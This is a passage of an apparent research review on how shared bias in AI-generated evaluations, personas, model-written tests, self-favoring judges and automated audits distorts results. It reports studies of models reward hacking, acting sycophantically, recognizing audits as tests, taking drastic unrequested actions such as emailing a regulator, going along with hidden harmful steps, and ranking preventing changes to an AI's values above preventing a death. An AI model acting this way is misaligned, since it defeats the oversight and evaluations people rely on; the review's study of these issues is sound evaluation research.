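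The personas' votes produced the correct winner in eight of nine cases, but the vote shares were far off. In California, 98.2% of the census-only personas voted for Kamala Harris and none for Donald Trump, while the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. In Wyoming, the personas' vote was similarly skewed, but toward Republicans. Every Black persona voted for Harris, compared with 83% of real Black voters.

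Li and Yao's results contain both context-specific and shared error. The exaggeration of each state's usual politics goes in opposite directions in California and Wyoming, so it would partly cancel in a national total. The added detail shifts results in the same direction in every state, so averaging over more states would not remove its effect.

By contrast, adding detail improved predictions when the detail came from real people. Li and Yao also had GPT-4.1 predict how 100 respondents in a Pew survey had answered questions about health care. The model was right 59% of the time on whether modern medical treatments are worth their cost, a question that splits Americans almost evenly, and 75% of the time when they added thirty more of each respondent's own answers about health. (It reached 94% on childhood vaccines, but 90% of the respondents gave the same answer to that question, so a constant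 guess would have done nearly as well.) The problem in the election simulation may therefore be less the amount of detail than who supplied it.

### How repeatable bias looks like precision

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) asked five models to invent a person to fit each of 826 completed personality questionnaires, including the person's gender, race and politics. GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires for an earlier project. Each model generated the whole population ten times and produced almost the same mix of people each time, which a researcher might take as a sign that the method is reliable. They then altered the questionnaires to give everyone the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behavior, and generated the populations again.

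| Model | Women, original questionnaires | Women, maximum psychoticism | Progressives, original questionnaires | Progressives, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 35% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 16% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 1% | 9% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 5% | 37% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 65% | 99% |

These are averages over ten populations for the original questionnaires and five for the altered ones. The standard deviation between populations was at most 2.6 percentage points for every figure. A researcher who used only GPT-3.5 would conclude, with a tiny margin of error, that people who answer like this are about 90% female. If she had used only Llama 3.1 70B, she would be just as confident that they are mostly men. The questionnaires don't determine whether these people are male or female, and the two models made different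 assumptions.

The altered questionnaires show that a skew can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's population went from 88% women to 97% non-binary people. Amidei and colleagues consider this a possible sign of a harmful stereotype, since they know of no research linking psychoticism to gender identity. Llama 3.1 70B instead made 94% of its people men, but the share of progressives rose in all five models. Some research links psychoticism to liberal views, so part of that rise may reflect a real correlation, though that would hardly explain a jump from 9% to 76%.

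Asking each persona the same question twice is a more direct way to check whether personas act as separate people. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) does this with an experiment in which people choose the color they associate with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". A person's two choices for a word tend to be closer to each other than to other people's choices, because people have their own associations. If 150 personas are 150 draws from one set of associations, a persona's two answers will differ from each other about as much as they differ from other personas' answers.

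The models came much closer to that second pattern than people did. Murthy and colleagues tested ten small models and found that none matched the human diversity of color associations. Describing a different person in each prompt raised diversity less than adding unrelated or even scrambled text, and raising the temperature did less than changing the prompt. In a second experiment, on how similar animals and politicians are, only a few models reached the human level. Americans disagree about politicians much more than about animals, and the models mostly failed to reproduce that difference.

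Larger and newer models have a related problem. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in the same 68-item workplace questionnaire the employees had completed. Within one respondent's questionnaire, the simulated answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for the humans. Switching between Lithuanian and English changed an answer by only 0.26 points on average. Neither an instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers eliminated the difference from the human data.

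This kind of bias can create findings as well as hide them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven indirect effects that were absent from the human data. In an indirect effect, one attitude influences another through a third. Four of the seven were present and statistically significant in the simulated data.

However, changing a person's role in the profile between manager and employee moved the simulated answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 that separates the real groups. A persona can therefore reflect real differences between groups even when the answers as a whole are too uniform.

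### Do better backstories remove the bias?

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, blame many of these failures on post-training, which they argue pushes a model toward the single voice of a cheerful, helpful assistant. They also argue that Li and colleagues were wrong to attribute the resulting biases to language models in general. A base model has no such single voice, so a researcher can get it to imitate a particular person by providing enough of that person's story. As evidence, they show that post-trained models are considerably worse than their base versions at predicting what people write on Reddit.

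In Moon and colleagues' own method, a base model first answers a long interview about an imaginary life. The researchers then match the resulting characters to the participants of a real experiment and give them the same task. One task was the dictator game, in which a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. American partisans share more with members of their own party than with members of the other, and the researchers wanted to reproduce the size of that gap.

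A richer context largely corrected three base models' underestimate of Republican favoritism. In a 2014 experiment, real Republicans gave 0.65 more to fellow Republicans than to Democrats. The models' gap was between 0.15 and 0.26 when they received only a short list of demographic facts in question-and-answer form, and between 0.58 and 0.73 with the backstories. But with the backstories alone, one model's average gap for both parties was 0.33, about half the human figure of 0.67. It reached 0.72 only after the researchers also told the model what year it was and added prompts to keep its character consistent.

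But the gap is a difference between two averages, so any bias that affects both equally cancels out. In that simulation, the characters' partisanship was realistic, but they gave away 18% to 32% more money than the real participants did across all four combinations of giver and recipient. In a simulation of a later experiment, the amounts were closer to the real ones, with errors in both directions, so the excess generosity was not a fixed property of the model either.

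Post-training may partly explain why model-written detail improved these simulations but made the elections worse. Murthy and colleagues also found that models usually became less diverse after training on human or AI preferences, although most of the versions without that training were still less diverse than people. Another difference is that Moon and colleagues matched their characters to real participants, so the model could not fill the sample with the sort of person it was most likely to generate, as it could in Li and colleagues' elections. Nobody has yet separated these two explanations by running the same elections with base models and matched backstories, so it is too early to attribute the whole difference to post-training.

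### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Researchers often test the stability of a model's preferences by paraphrasing the question or reordering the answers. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that such tests leave the task unchanged. They asked five models to make a choice between two options, such as picking the country with the more interesting culture, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, "neutral" condition, they asked only the question. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

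For Llama 3.3 70B, switching tasks significantly changed the ranking of countries in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce. But *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier studies of political questionnaires in which paraphrasing sometimes flipped a model's answer. Larger models were more robust but still affected.

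On matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", all five models moved toward poorer countries when writing a video script and toward richer ones when answering the bare question. Kerche and colleagues had earlier put 20.3 million comparisons to GPT-4o-mini, all as bare questions, and concluded that it favors the richer part of the world. The answers were highly consistent, but Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare-question format has its own slant, which all of those comparisons would share.

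They also had the models choose between 50 outcomes, which included one death averted, a sum of money received and a nuclear war. The broad order hardly changed from one task to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but finer judgments were less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about two and a half times as high in one task as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks. An evaluator who used only school essays could have raised a serious alarm about a ranking that never appeared in news articles.

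Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the task changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants to read, but the evaluator's margin of error is the same either way.

### What a wider range of contexts can average out

These results suggest splitting the shared bias b into two parts. One part, b₀, is the same whatever the format, and the other, f, is common to all contexts of one format, such as school essays or free-form personas. If the evaluator divides N contexts equally among F formats, and the format biases are independent and average zero, then

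expected squared error = Var(b₀) + Var(f)/F + Var(u)/N

Suppose b₀ and f each have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the context-specific error has a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the earlier example. With 100 scenarios in a single format, the typical error is 0.071. Spreading the same 100 scenarios over ten formats reduces it to 0.053. This reduction is worthwhile and adds no running cost, but the typical error would not fall below 0.050 however many formats she used.

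The evidence roughly suggests which biases belong in each part. The fine ranking of outcomes and the gender of invented people depend heavily on the task or the traits in the prompt, so a wider range of contexts should average out some of their bias. The narrow spread of simulated survey answers looks more like b₀, since it persisted despite a change of language, instructions against bias and examples of real answers. The errors on Fermi questions are harder to place because resampling and debate barely changed them on a given question, but a better prompt reduced the models' general tendency to overestimate.

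A bias that visibly changes between contexts still may not cancel, because the formula assumes that the format biases average zero. In Li and Yao's nine states, the added detail could move California's personas at most 1.8 percentage points toward Harris, since 98.2% of them already supported her, while Wyoming's could move much further. But all nine states moved in the same direction, so averaging over them does not remove the part of the shift they share.

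## What happens when a model writes the tests?

Writing a test means choosing topics, wording questions, setting the difficulty, making an answer key and scoring the answers. When one model does all of this, its bias can enter at any step.

### Wrong answers in the key

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model gains from taking its own test. Seven models each wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took every test. Some tests were harder than others, so Yuan and colleagues divided each model's score by the average score on that test. They then subtracted the model's same ratio on a human-written benchmark. On average, a model's relative score was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics test than on the human-written one, and 0.058 higher on its own language test.

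To find out where the advantage came from, they let the model supply one ingredient of the test at a time.

| What the model supplied | Advantage in mathematics | Advantage in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The answer key to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key mattered most, because a model's errors in the key can raise its own score and lower the scores of models that answer correctly. Suppose the answer to a problem is 14, but the model that writes the test gets 12. It puts 12 in the key, answers 12 when it takes the test, and gets the point, while a model that answers 14 loses the point.

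The sizes are approximate, and the three parts must overlap in mathematics, where they add up to 0.137 but the total is 0.103. To isolate the effect of the choice of questions, Yuan and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, do the rewording and answering in place of people. They also found that some models had probably seen the human benchmarks in training, which made those models look worse than they should on every generated test.

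In an evaluation of deception, the judge's standard for what counts as deception takes the place of an answer key, as in the earlier example of flattering omissions.

### Is the bias in the writing or the scoring?

Translation also has no single correct answer. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal et al., 2025) uses it to separate the test writer's bias from the judge's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four less common languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and then translated all three models' texts into English. Xu and colleagues ranked the translations and measured how much higher each model ranked on its own benchmark than on the other two models' benchmarks.

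They measured the effect of a model writing the tests by having a separate translation-scoring program do the judging, and the effect of a model judging by using texts written by people. The table shows how many places each model gained in a ranking of three.

| Model | Wrote the texts | Judged the translations | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
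| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

When a model both wrote the tests and judged the answers, it came first on its own benchmark in all three cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but their figures only partly support this. Doing both jobs gave every model a bigger advantage than writing alone, but only Claude gained more from both than from judging alone. Judging therefore looks like the larger source of bias here, although the judging figures come from different texts, so the comparison is rough.

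The writer's bias persisted even though the prompts specified a topic, length and style for each text. Each model's texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to the other models' texts. Some of this similarity came from a malfunction. About 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating a phrase. In an Aymara passage about cell phones, Gemini repeated one word dozens of times, then translated the passage as a normal sentence ending in "various other activities". Gemini removed these repetitions in translation somewhat more often than the other two models did, which improved its scores on its own test.

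Models also wrote texts that were easier to translate when they had to supply a reference translation with each one. The translation error score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7, while the score for Claude's fell only from 4.1 to 3.9. Gemini probably avoided writing things it could not translate.

These effects mostly disappeared in English. When the models wrote the texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, no model gained more than 0.15 places. On open-ended chatbot questions in English, the advantage was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and about 0.2 places for GPT-4.1. Safety evaluations are mostly in English, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to how much the models that generate those evaluations favor themselves.

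### How well do the corrections work?

To get more varied texts, Xu and colleagues kept the 50 of each model's 200 texts that least resembled the rest. The writer's advantage was smaller with these than with the 50 most repetitive texts, falling from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. But the more varied texts didn't correct the judge's bias. When each model also judged, Claude's advantage fell only from 0.69 to 0.60, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

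Yuan and colleagues corrected each source of bias separately. The models pooled their lists of topics, paraphrased each other's questions, and revised their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. In mathematics, the three corrections together reduced the average advantage only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing questions from several generators into one test then reduced it to 0.022. Giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the pooled results reduced it to 0.014.

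Most of this improvement looks like dilution. A model that writes a seventh of the questions can gain only about a seventh of the advantage it would get from writing them all. In a plain mixture, the advantage was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. As the error model predicts, making the test longer did not reduce the advantage, which stayed at 0.021 when Yuan and colleagues went from 50 to 200 questions per subtask without changing the mixture.

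The self-bias score measures only favoritism, so a low score doesn't mean that the test is accurate. If all seven generators leave out the same difficult topic, no model gains an advantage over the others, and the score stays at zero. Weighting generators by their agreement with the pool could even reinforce an error that most of them share. The correlation between the mathematics results and those from the human-written benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94, which is better evidence for the method.

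### Audits that a model makes up as it goes

In a behavioral audit, the questions aren't fixed in advance. With Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, a researcher gives the auditor model a short instruction about what to investigate. The auditor invents a situation, writes the subject's instructions and the user's messages, and defines the tools the subject can use. If the subject tries to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript, usually from 1 to 10. Bloom also automates the choice of scenarios.

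The auditor therefore influences both the situation the subject faces and how hard it pushes the subject to misbehave. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on the auditor and its materials. They ran Petri on coding agents with two auditors and two subjects. The auditor received either no extra material, a real codebase to use as inspiration, or transcripts of the subject taking a related benchmark. A panel of three other models judged the audits. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Each average comes from 20 audits, except one that comes from 18.

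| Auditor | Subject | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

An evaluator who used Grok 4.5 to audit itself would report a score of 1.3 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.7) with the codebase, but 9.1 (8.7 to 9.4) with the transcripts. Both intervals are narrow, and she could not tell from either one that the other result was possible.

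The transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and giving the auditor only the abstract produced most of the same increase. The auditor seems to have benefited mainly from a better description of reward hacking, rather than from learning about its subject. The effect of the transcripts also disappeared when Slater and colleagues used another team's instructions for the same behavior, although a set of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

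Comparing two subjects doesn't reliably cancel the auditor's influence. On sycophancy, which here means supporting a bad code change under user pressure, DeepSeek scored 2.35 points higher than Grok when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 5.05 points higher when Grok was the auditor. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the codebase, DeepSeek scored 0.9 points lower than Grok. With only 20 audits per average, that reversal could be due to chance, but the effect of the extra material differed between pairs by more than chance would easily explain. Grok didn't consistently favor itself as an auditor. It elicited less sycophancy from itself than from DeepSeek, but more reward hacking.

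How serious this is depends on the purpose of the audit. If the evaluator wants to know whether a model will ever hack its reward, she should use the auditor and materials that produce the most reward hacking, and a score of 9.1 is a useful finding. If she wants to know how often it happens in ordinary use, neither 1.3 nor 9.1 measures that.

### Can a subject recognize all the scenarios at once?

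A subject that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Suppose an assistant would deceive people in 20% of real situations but in only 2% of situations it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of the evaluator's 100 scenarios, she will measure a rate of about 11%. If the generator puts the same telltale secret memo in all of them and the assistant recognizes every one, she will measure about 2%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. In the first case, she might notice that some scenarios produce much more deception than others and investigate, but in the second, the results would look consistent and reassure her.

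Models are good at telling audits from real use, at least when asked. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed a copy of the subject one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%, Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. More capable models may be better at this. In a separate set of audits run by Opus 4.7, the small model Haiku 4.5 picked the audit 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7.

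At least some of the cues come from the simulation rather than the topic. Ahlqvist and colleagues began some audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, then compared each audit with the original session. Even with their best single technique for improving realism, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the audit as the more realistic of the two less than 20% of the time. An evaluator could therefore change the topic of every scenario and still leave cues that the subject recognizes.

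It is less clear whether these cues are specific to one generator. Ahlqvist and colleagues mostly used Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and also tried Opus 4.7, which comes from the same company. They did not test whether a subject that recognizes one generator's scenarios would be fooled by another's. A model that can spot an audit when asked also may not notice one unprompted or change its behavior. Models voice suspicion in a much smaller share of audits, though they may have suspicions they don't voice.

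Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two ways of making audits more realistic. In the first, the auditor drafts several versions of each action, a copy of the subject criticizes them, and the audit continues with the version that looks most like real use. With this method, Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 picked it 6% of the time, up from 1%. The second method runs the subject inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so its instructions and tools are genuine. In coding audits, this raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but most other models' rates rose by only one to three percentage points.

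The first method also changed what the audits found. Scores for concerning behavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior consisted of drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator. These tended to happen when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and no human within reach. The more realistic audits never produced that combination. Sonnet 4.6 often refused blatant requests in the ordinary audits but went along with harmful steps hidden in routine work. The auditor's tendency to write melodramatic scenarios therefore made GPT-5.5 look worse and Sonnet 4.6 look better. This doesn't show that recognizing a test caused the difference, because the realistic audits also put the models in different situations.

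A drawback of using the subject as the critic is that it gains some control over its own test. When writing criticisms, GPT-5.5 took the purpose of the audit into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and the audits of GPT-5.5 drifted furthest from their original instructions. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had Opus 4.8 write the criticisms instead, the audits of GPT-5.5 stayed closer to those instructions.

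### Results that survive a new scenario writer

An evaluator can check for the generator's influence by having a different model write the scenarios. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, a study of how 49 models provide emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four topics, including loneliness, and GPT-5.4 wrote them for three others, including grief. Each company's models changed in a characteristic way from one release to the next. For example, the Claude 4.5 models changed mainly in what Huang and colleagues class as cognitive skills, while Gemini models changed mainly in emotional ones. These patterns were the same in all seven topics, whichever model had written the scenarios.

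This is good evidence that the patterns aren't just a product of one generator's style. But each topic had only one writer, so the check can't measure how much the writer affected the scores. If GPT-5.4 wrote harder scenarios, for example, the scores would look the same as if grief were a harder topic. Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge for every topic, so a bias in its scoring could also have produced the same pattern in each.

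*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with images and tools, includes a cleaner test of swapping the model that writes the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original scenarios, and GPT-5.4 wrote new ones from the same outlines. The agents ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.80), and GPT-5.4 had no advantage on its own scenarios. But GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 39% to 31% on the new set, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 35% to 26%. Some of the new scenarios may have been impossible to solve, since they weren't put through the solvability check and expert review used for the originals.

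A similar swap in *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models protect other people's personal information, gave a rank correlation of about 0.93 and changed average accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. The swap used just 17 new scenarios. The models also ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, so much of the ranking would have been easy to reproduce. Changing the generator seems fairly unlikely to alter the ranking of models that differ widely in ability, but more likely to affect absolute scores or a small gap between two good models.

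Huang and colleagues also changed the model that played the person seeking support. They had found that GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back unwanted advice, scoring 2.44 points lower on a ten-point scale. With simulated users from three different model families, GPT-5 still scored lower, but the gap ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points depending on which model played the user.

### Do judges favor their own answers?

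Changing the judge had a larger effect on another of Huang and colleagues' results. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.42 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 at holding back advice. The gap shrank to 1.00 when GPT-5.4 judged the same conversations and to 0.38 when GLM-5 did. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have improved, but its own ratings seem to exaggerate the improvement.

A judge may give its own answers high marks because they really are better, so high marks alone don't show bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. To account for differences in quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven.

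All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models also ranked them near the top, at about 2.0. Its measured bias was therefore 0.97 places, and could hardly have been higher, since no answer can rank above first.

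For the weakest models, counting wins can hide a bias toward their own answers. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 19% of the competition, but the other judges ranked them even lower. Scores can hide this bias too. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but gave them lower scores, probably because it scored every model strictly.

The measure slightly exaggerates self-preference. When an outside judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other answers down, so even a neutral judge would appear to favor itself a little. With biases of this average size, the effect would be around 0.15 places, which is too small to explain the overall result.

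Hiding the names of the models didn't help. When Ansari and colleagues revealed them for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference either. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as a familiar style or a shared idea of what makes an answer good. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

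These comparisons show that a judge disagrees with the other judges about its own answers, but they don't show which of them is right. GPT-5.6 Sol might be rewarding a medical strength that the other seven models overlook. The physicians' review that could help settle this is incomplete.

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine older models answer 596 prompts and judge the answers, while trained people scored the same answers. They estimated how many extra points each judge gave its own answers compared with other models' answers that people had scored equally well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers extra points, two older Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. Self-preference therefore isn't universal, though it may be more common among recent models.

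Human scores are imperfect too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' annotators often gave identical scores, but their agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.28 where 1 is perfect. If a judge's own answers are better in ways the human scores only partly capture, the method will count some of that real quality as self-preference.

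## Do many simulated studies by one model count as many studies?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that combining results can go badly wrong even if every test is sound and every judge is fair. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. The plan ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. This estimate can be far too confident if the studies behind it are uncertain for the same reasons, even when each study is correct and reports its own uncertainty accurately.

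Bowkis and colleagues find those shared reasons in the agents, the people who review their work, and the research process. The agents share weights and training. The reviewers share blind spots, which become more dangerous when training rewards agents for work that people approve of, because the remaining errors are mostly ones reviewers miss. Studies by different agents may also rely on the same theory or method, so replacing the common model would solve only part of the problem.

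Human research has these weaknesses too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make them worse, partly because shared weights add a new kind of correlation and agents can write far more papers than anyone can check against each other. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures eventually expose a shared mistake. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before that happens. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this view without measuring or estimating how correlated AI-written studies are.

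### Ten papers and one assumption

The example of ten papers that share an assumption has no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, the chance of a fault in the new system is 0.2. If there is no fault, each paper reports "no fault" with probability 0.9. If there is a fault, the result depends on an assumption that all ten papers make, such as a theory of why AI agents behave as they do. This assumption fails with probability 0.1. When it holds, each paper reports "no fault" with probability 0.3. When it fails, the tests are aimed at the wrong place, and each paper reports "no fault" with probability 0.9, the same as if there were no fault.

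All ten papers report "no fault". A reader who treats them as independent calculates that a single paper misses a fault with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.4, so each paper multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.4. The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and after ten papers they are 0.25 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 2.6 in 100,000.

That calculation lets the assumption hold or fail separately for each paper, much like the faulty simulation that drew a new shared bias for every context. In fact it holds or fails once, for all ten:

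P(ten clean reports, given a fault) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349

P(ten clean reports, given no fault) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.3487

The ratio is 0.100, so the odds of a fault are 0.025, more than 900 times the first answer.

| Papers reporting "no fault" | Odds of a fault if independent | Odds of a fault with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
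| 5 | 0.0026 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.000026 | 0.025 |

A hundred papers would still leave the odds at 0.025. If the assumption fails, a clean report is equally likely with or without a fault, so more such reports can't lower the odds below 0.25 × 0.1. One clean report from a paper that didn't rely on the assumption, but also missed faults with probability 0.3, would cut the odds to about 0.008.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.1 probability that the assumption is false, and the papers provide almost no evidence about that number. Ten clean reports raise it only from 10% to about 12%. The example is also extreme because the papers give no information about the fault when the assumption fails. If they missed the fault with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9 in that case, ten papers would lower the odds of a fault to about 0.008, and further papers would keep lowering them slowly.

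### Huskies and tomatoes

Bowkis and colleagues trace the problem to learning the prior, a 2020 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano wanted human judgment, rather than the tendencies of a neural network, to determine how an AI system generalizes from more data than anyone could read. The system would search for a set of background statements that people find plausible and that predicts the known data well. To score a candidate set, the system needs the probability that all its statements are true, which people would supply, perhaps with help from AI.

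*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) explains why they might not be able to. It is mostly notes by Geoffrey Irving, who is also one of the researchers behind the ten-paper example. Irving imagines four statements that say, in slightly different words, that a husky is a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. A fifth says that tomatoes are usually red. Each is true with probability 0.9. The husky statements are true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9, and adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.8. Multiplying all five probabilities as if they were independent would give 0.59.

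The husky statements obviously belong together. But a language model could probably generate a long series of statements that runs from huskies to tomatoes, with each one closely related to the one before. There would be no natural place to divide that series into independent groups. Irving hoped that the probability of the whole might follow from the probabilities of small groups of statements, but couldn't say exactly what that would require.

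Checking papers two at a time isn't enough, as Bowkis and colleagues also point out. Suppose each of three papers is wrong half the time, and any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. The chance that all three are wrong could still be anywhere from zero, if the number of wrong papers is always even, to a quarter, if it is always odd.

People usually cope by basing an argument on a few statements whose connections they can think through. Irving notes that somebody can abuse this by picking statements that only seem independent. Rohin Shah suggested that two AI systems could debate the question, repeatedly splitting the text in half until they disagreed about a single sentence. Shah accepted that a person couldn't immediately judge how likely that sentence is given the rest of the text, so the systems would have to debate that as well. Irving didn't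 know what such a debate would look like, or whether people could check it. Shah also worried that a smart enough system would find misleading arguments that exploit any simplifying assumption. Irving thought a large enough safety margin might account for such arguments. Four years later, Bowkis and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved.

### A hundred and fifty analysts, one dataset

Copies of an AI model working as researchers often disagree, which might seem to show that they don't all make the same mistake. The evidence of disagreement comes from a type of study that social scientists first did with people. In a 2018 study, 29 teams analyzed the same data to find out whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

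Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents the soccer data, results from a trial of AI coding tools, and an American election survey. They used four models and five prompts, which ranged from skepticism about the hypothesis to an order to find support for it by any means. The agents on each task had to estimate the same quantity but could choose their own methods. An AI auditor checked all 4,946 analyses for serious errors and passed 3,303.

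Even the analyses that passed reached opposite conclusions. Depending on the dataset, the most biased prompt raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points compared with the most skeptical one. Just telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made much less difference. A hundred analyses run with the same slanted prompt would therefore all share its slant.

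The study also revealed two ways analyses can share errors. In early runs, some agents recalled the published soccer findings from their training data instead of analyzing the data in front of them. Such agents would agree with each other and with the literature without adding evidence. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own model's analyses and between 26% and 48% of the others'. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, but an auditor could easily miss the kind of error it would make itself.

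Human reviewers might not do much better. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that giving agents different personas was enough to make them draw opposite conclusions from the same data. 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. A reviewer who reads one sound-looking report can't tell that an agent with another persona would have produced an equally sound-looking report with the opposite conclusion.

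The results of many analyses can also depend mostly on very few choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents study ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. When the agents estimated the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of their answers spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether they measured volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. On this question, the 150 analyses were close to two analyses repeated many times. A single choice also explained most of the variation on two of the other five questions, but no more than 21% on the remaining three. The agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams had, and the two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, tended to use different methods.

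Gao and Xiao then had the agents revise their work. Written peer review by other AI agents barely changed the spread of answers. Letting the agents see the five top-rated reports removed much of the spread, largely because they imitated those reports. Someone reading only the final versions could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents found and copied each other's output.

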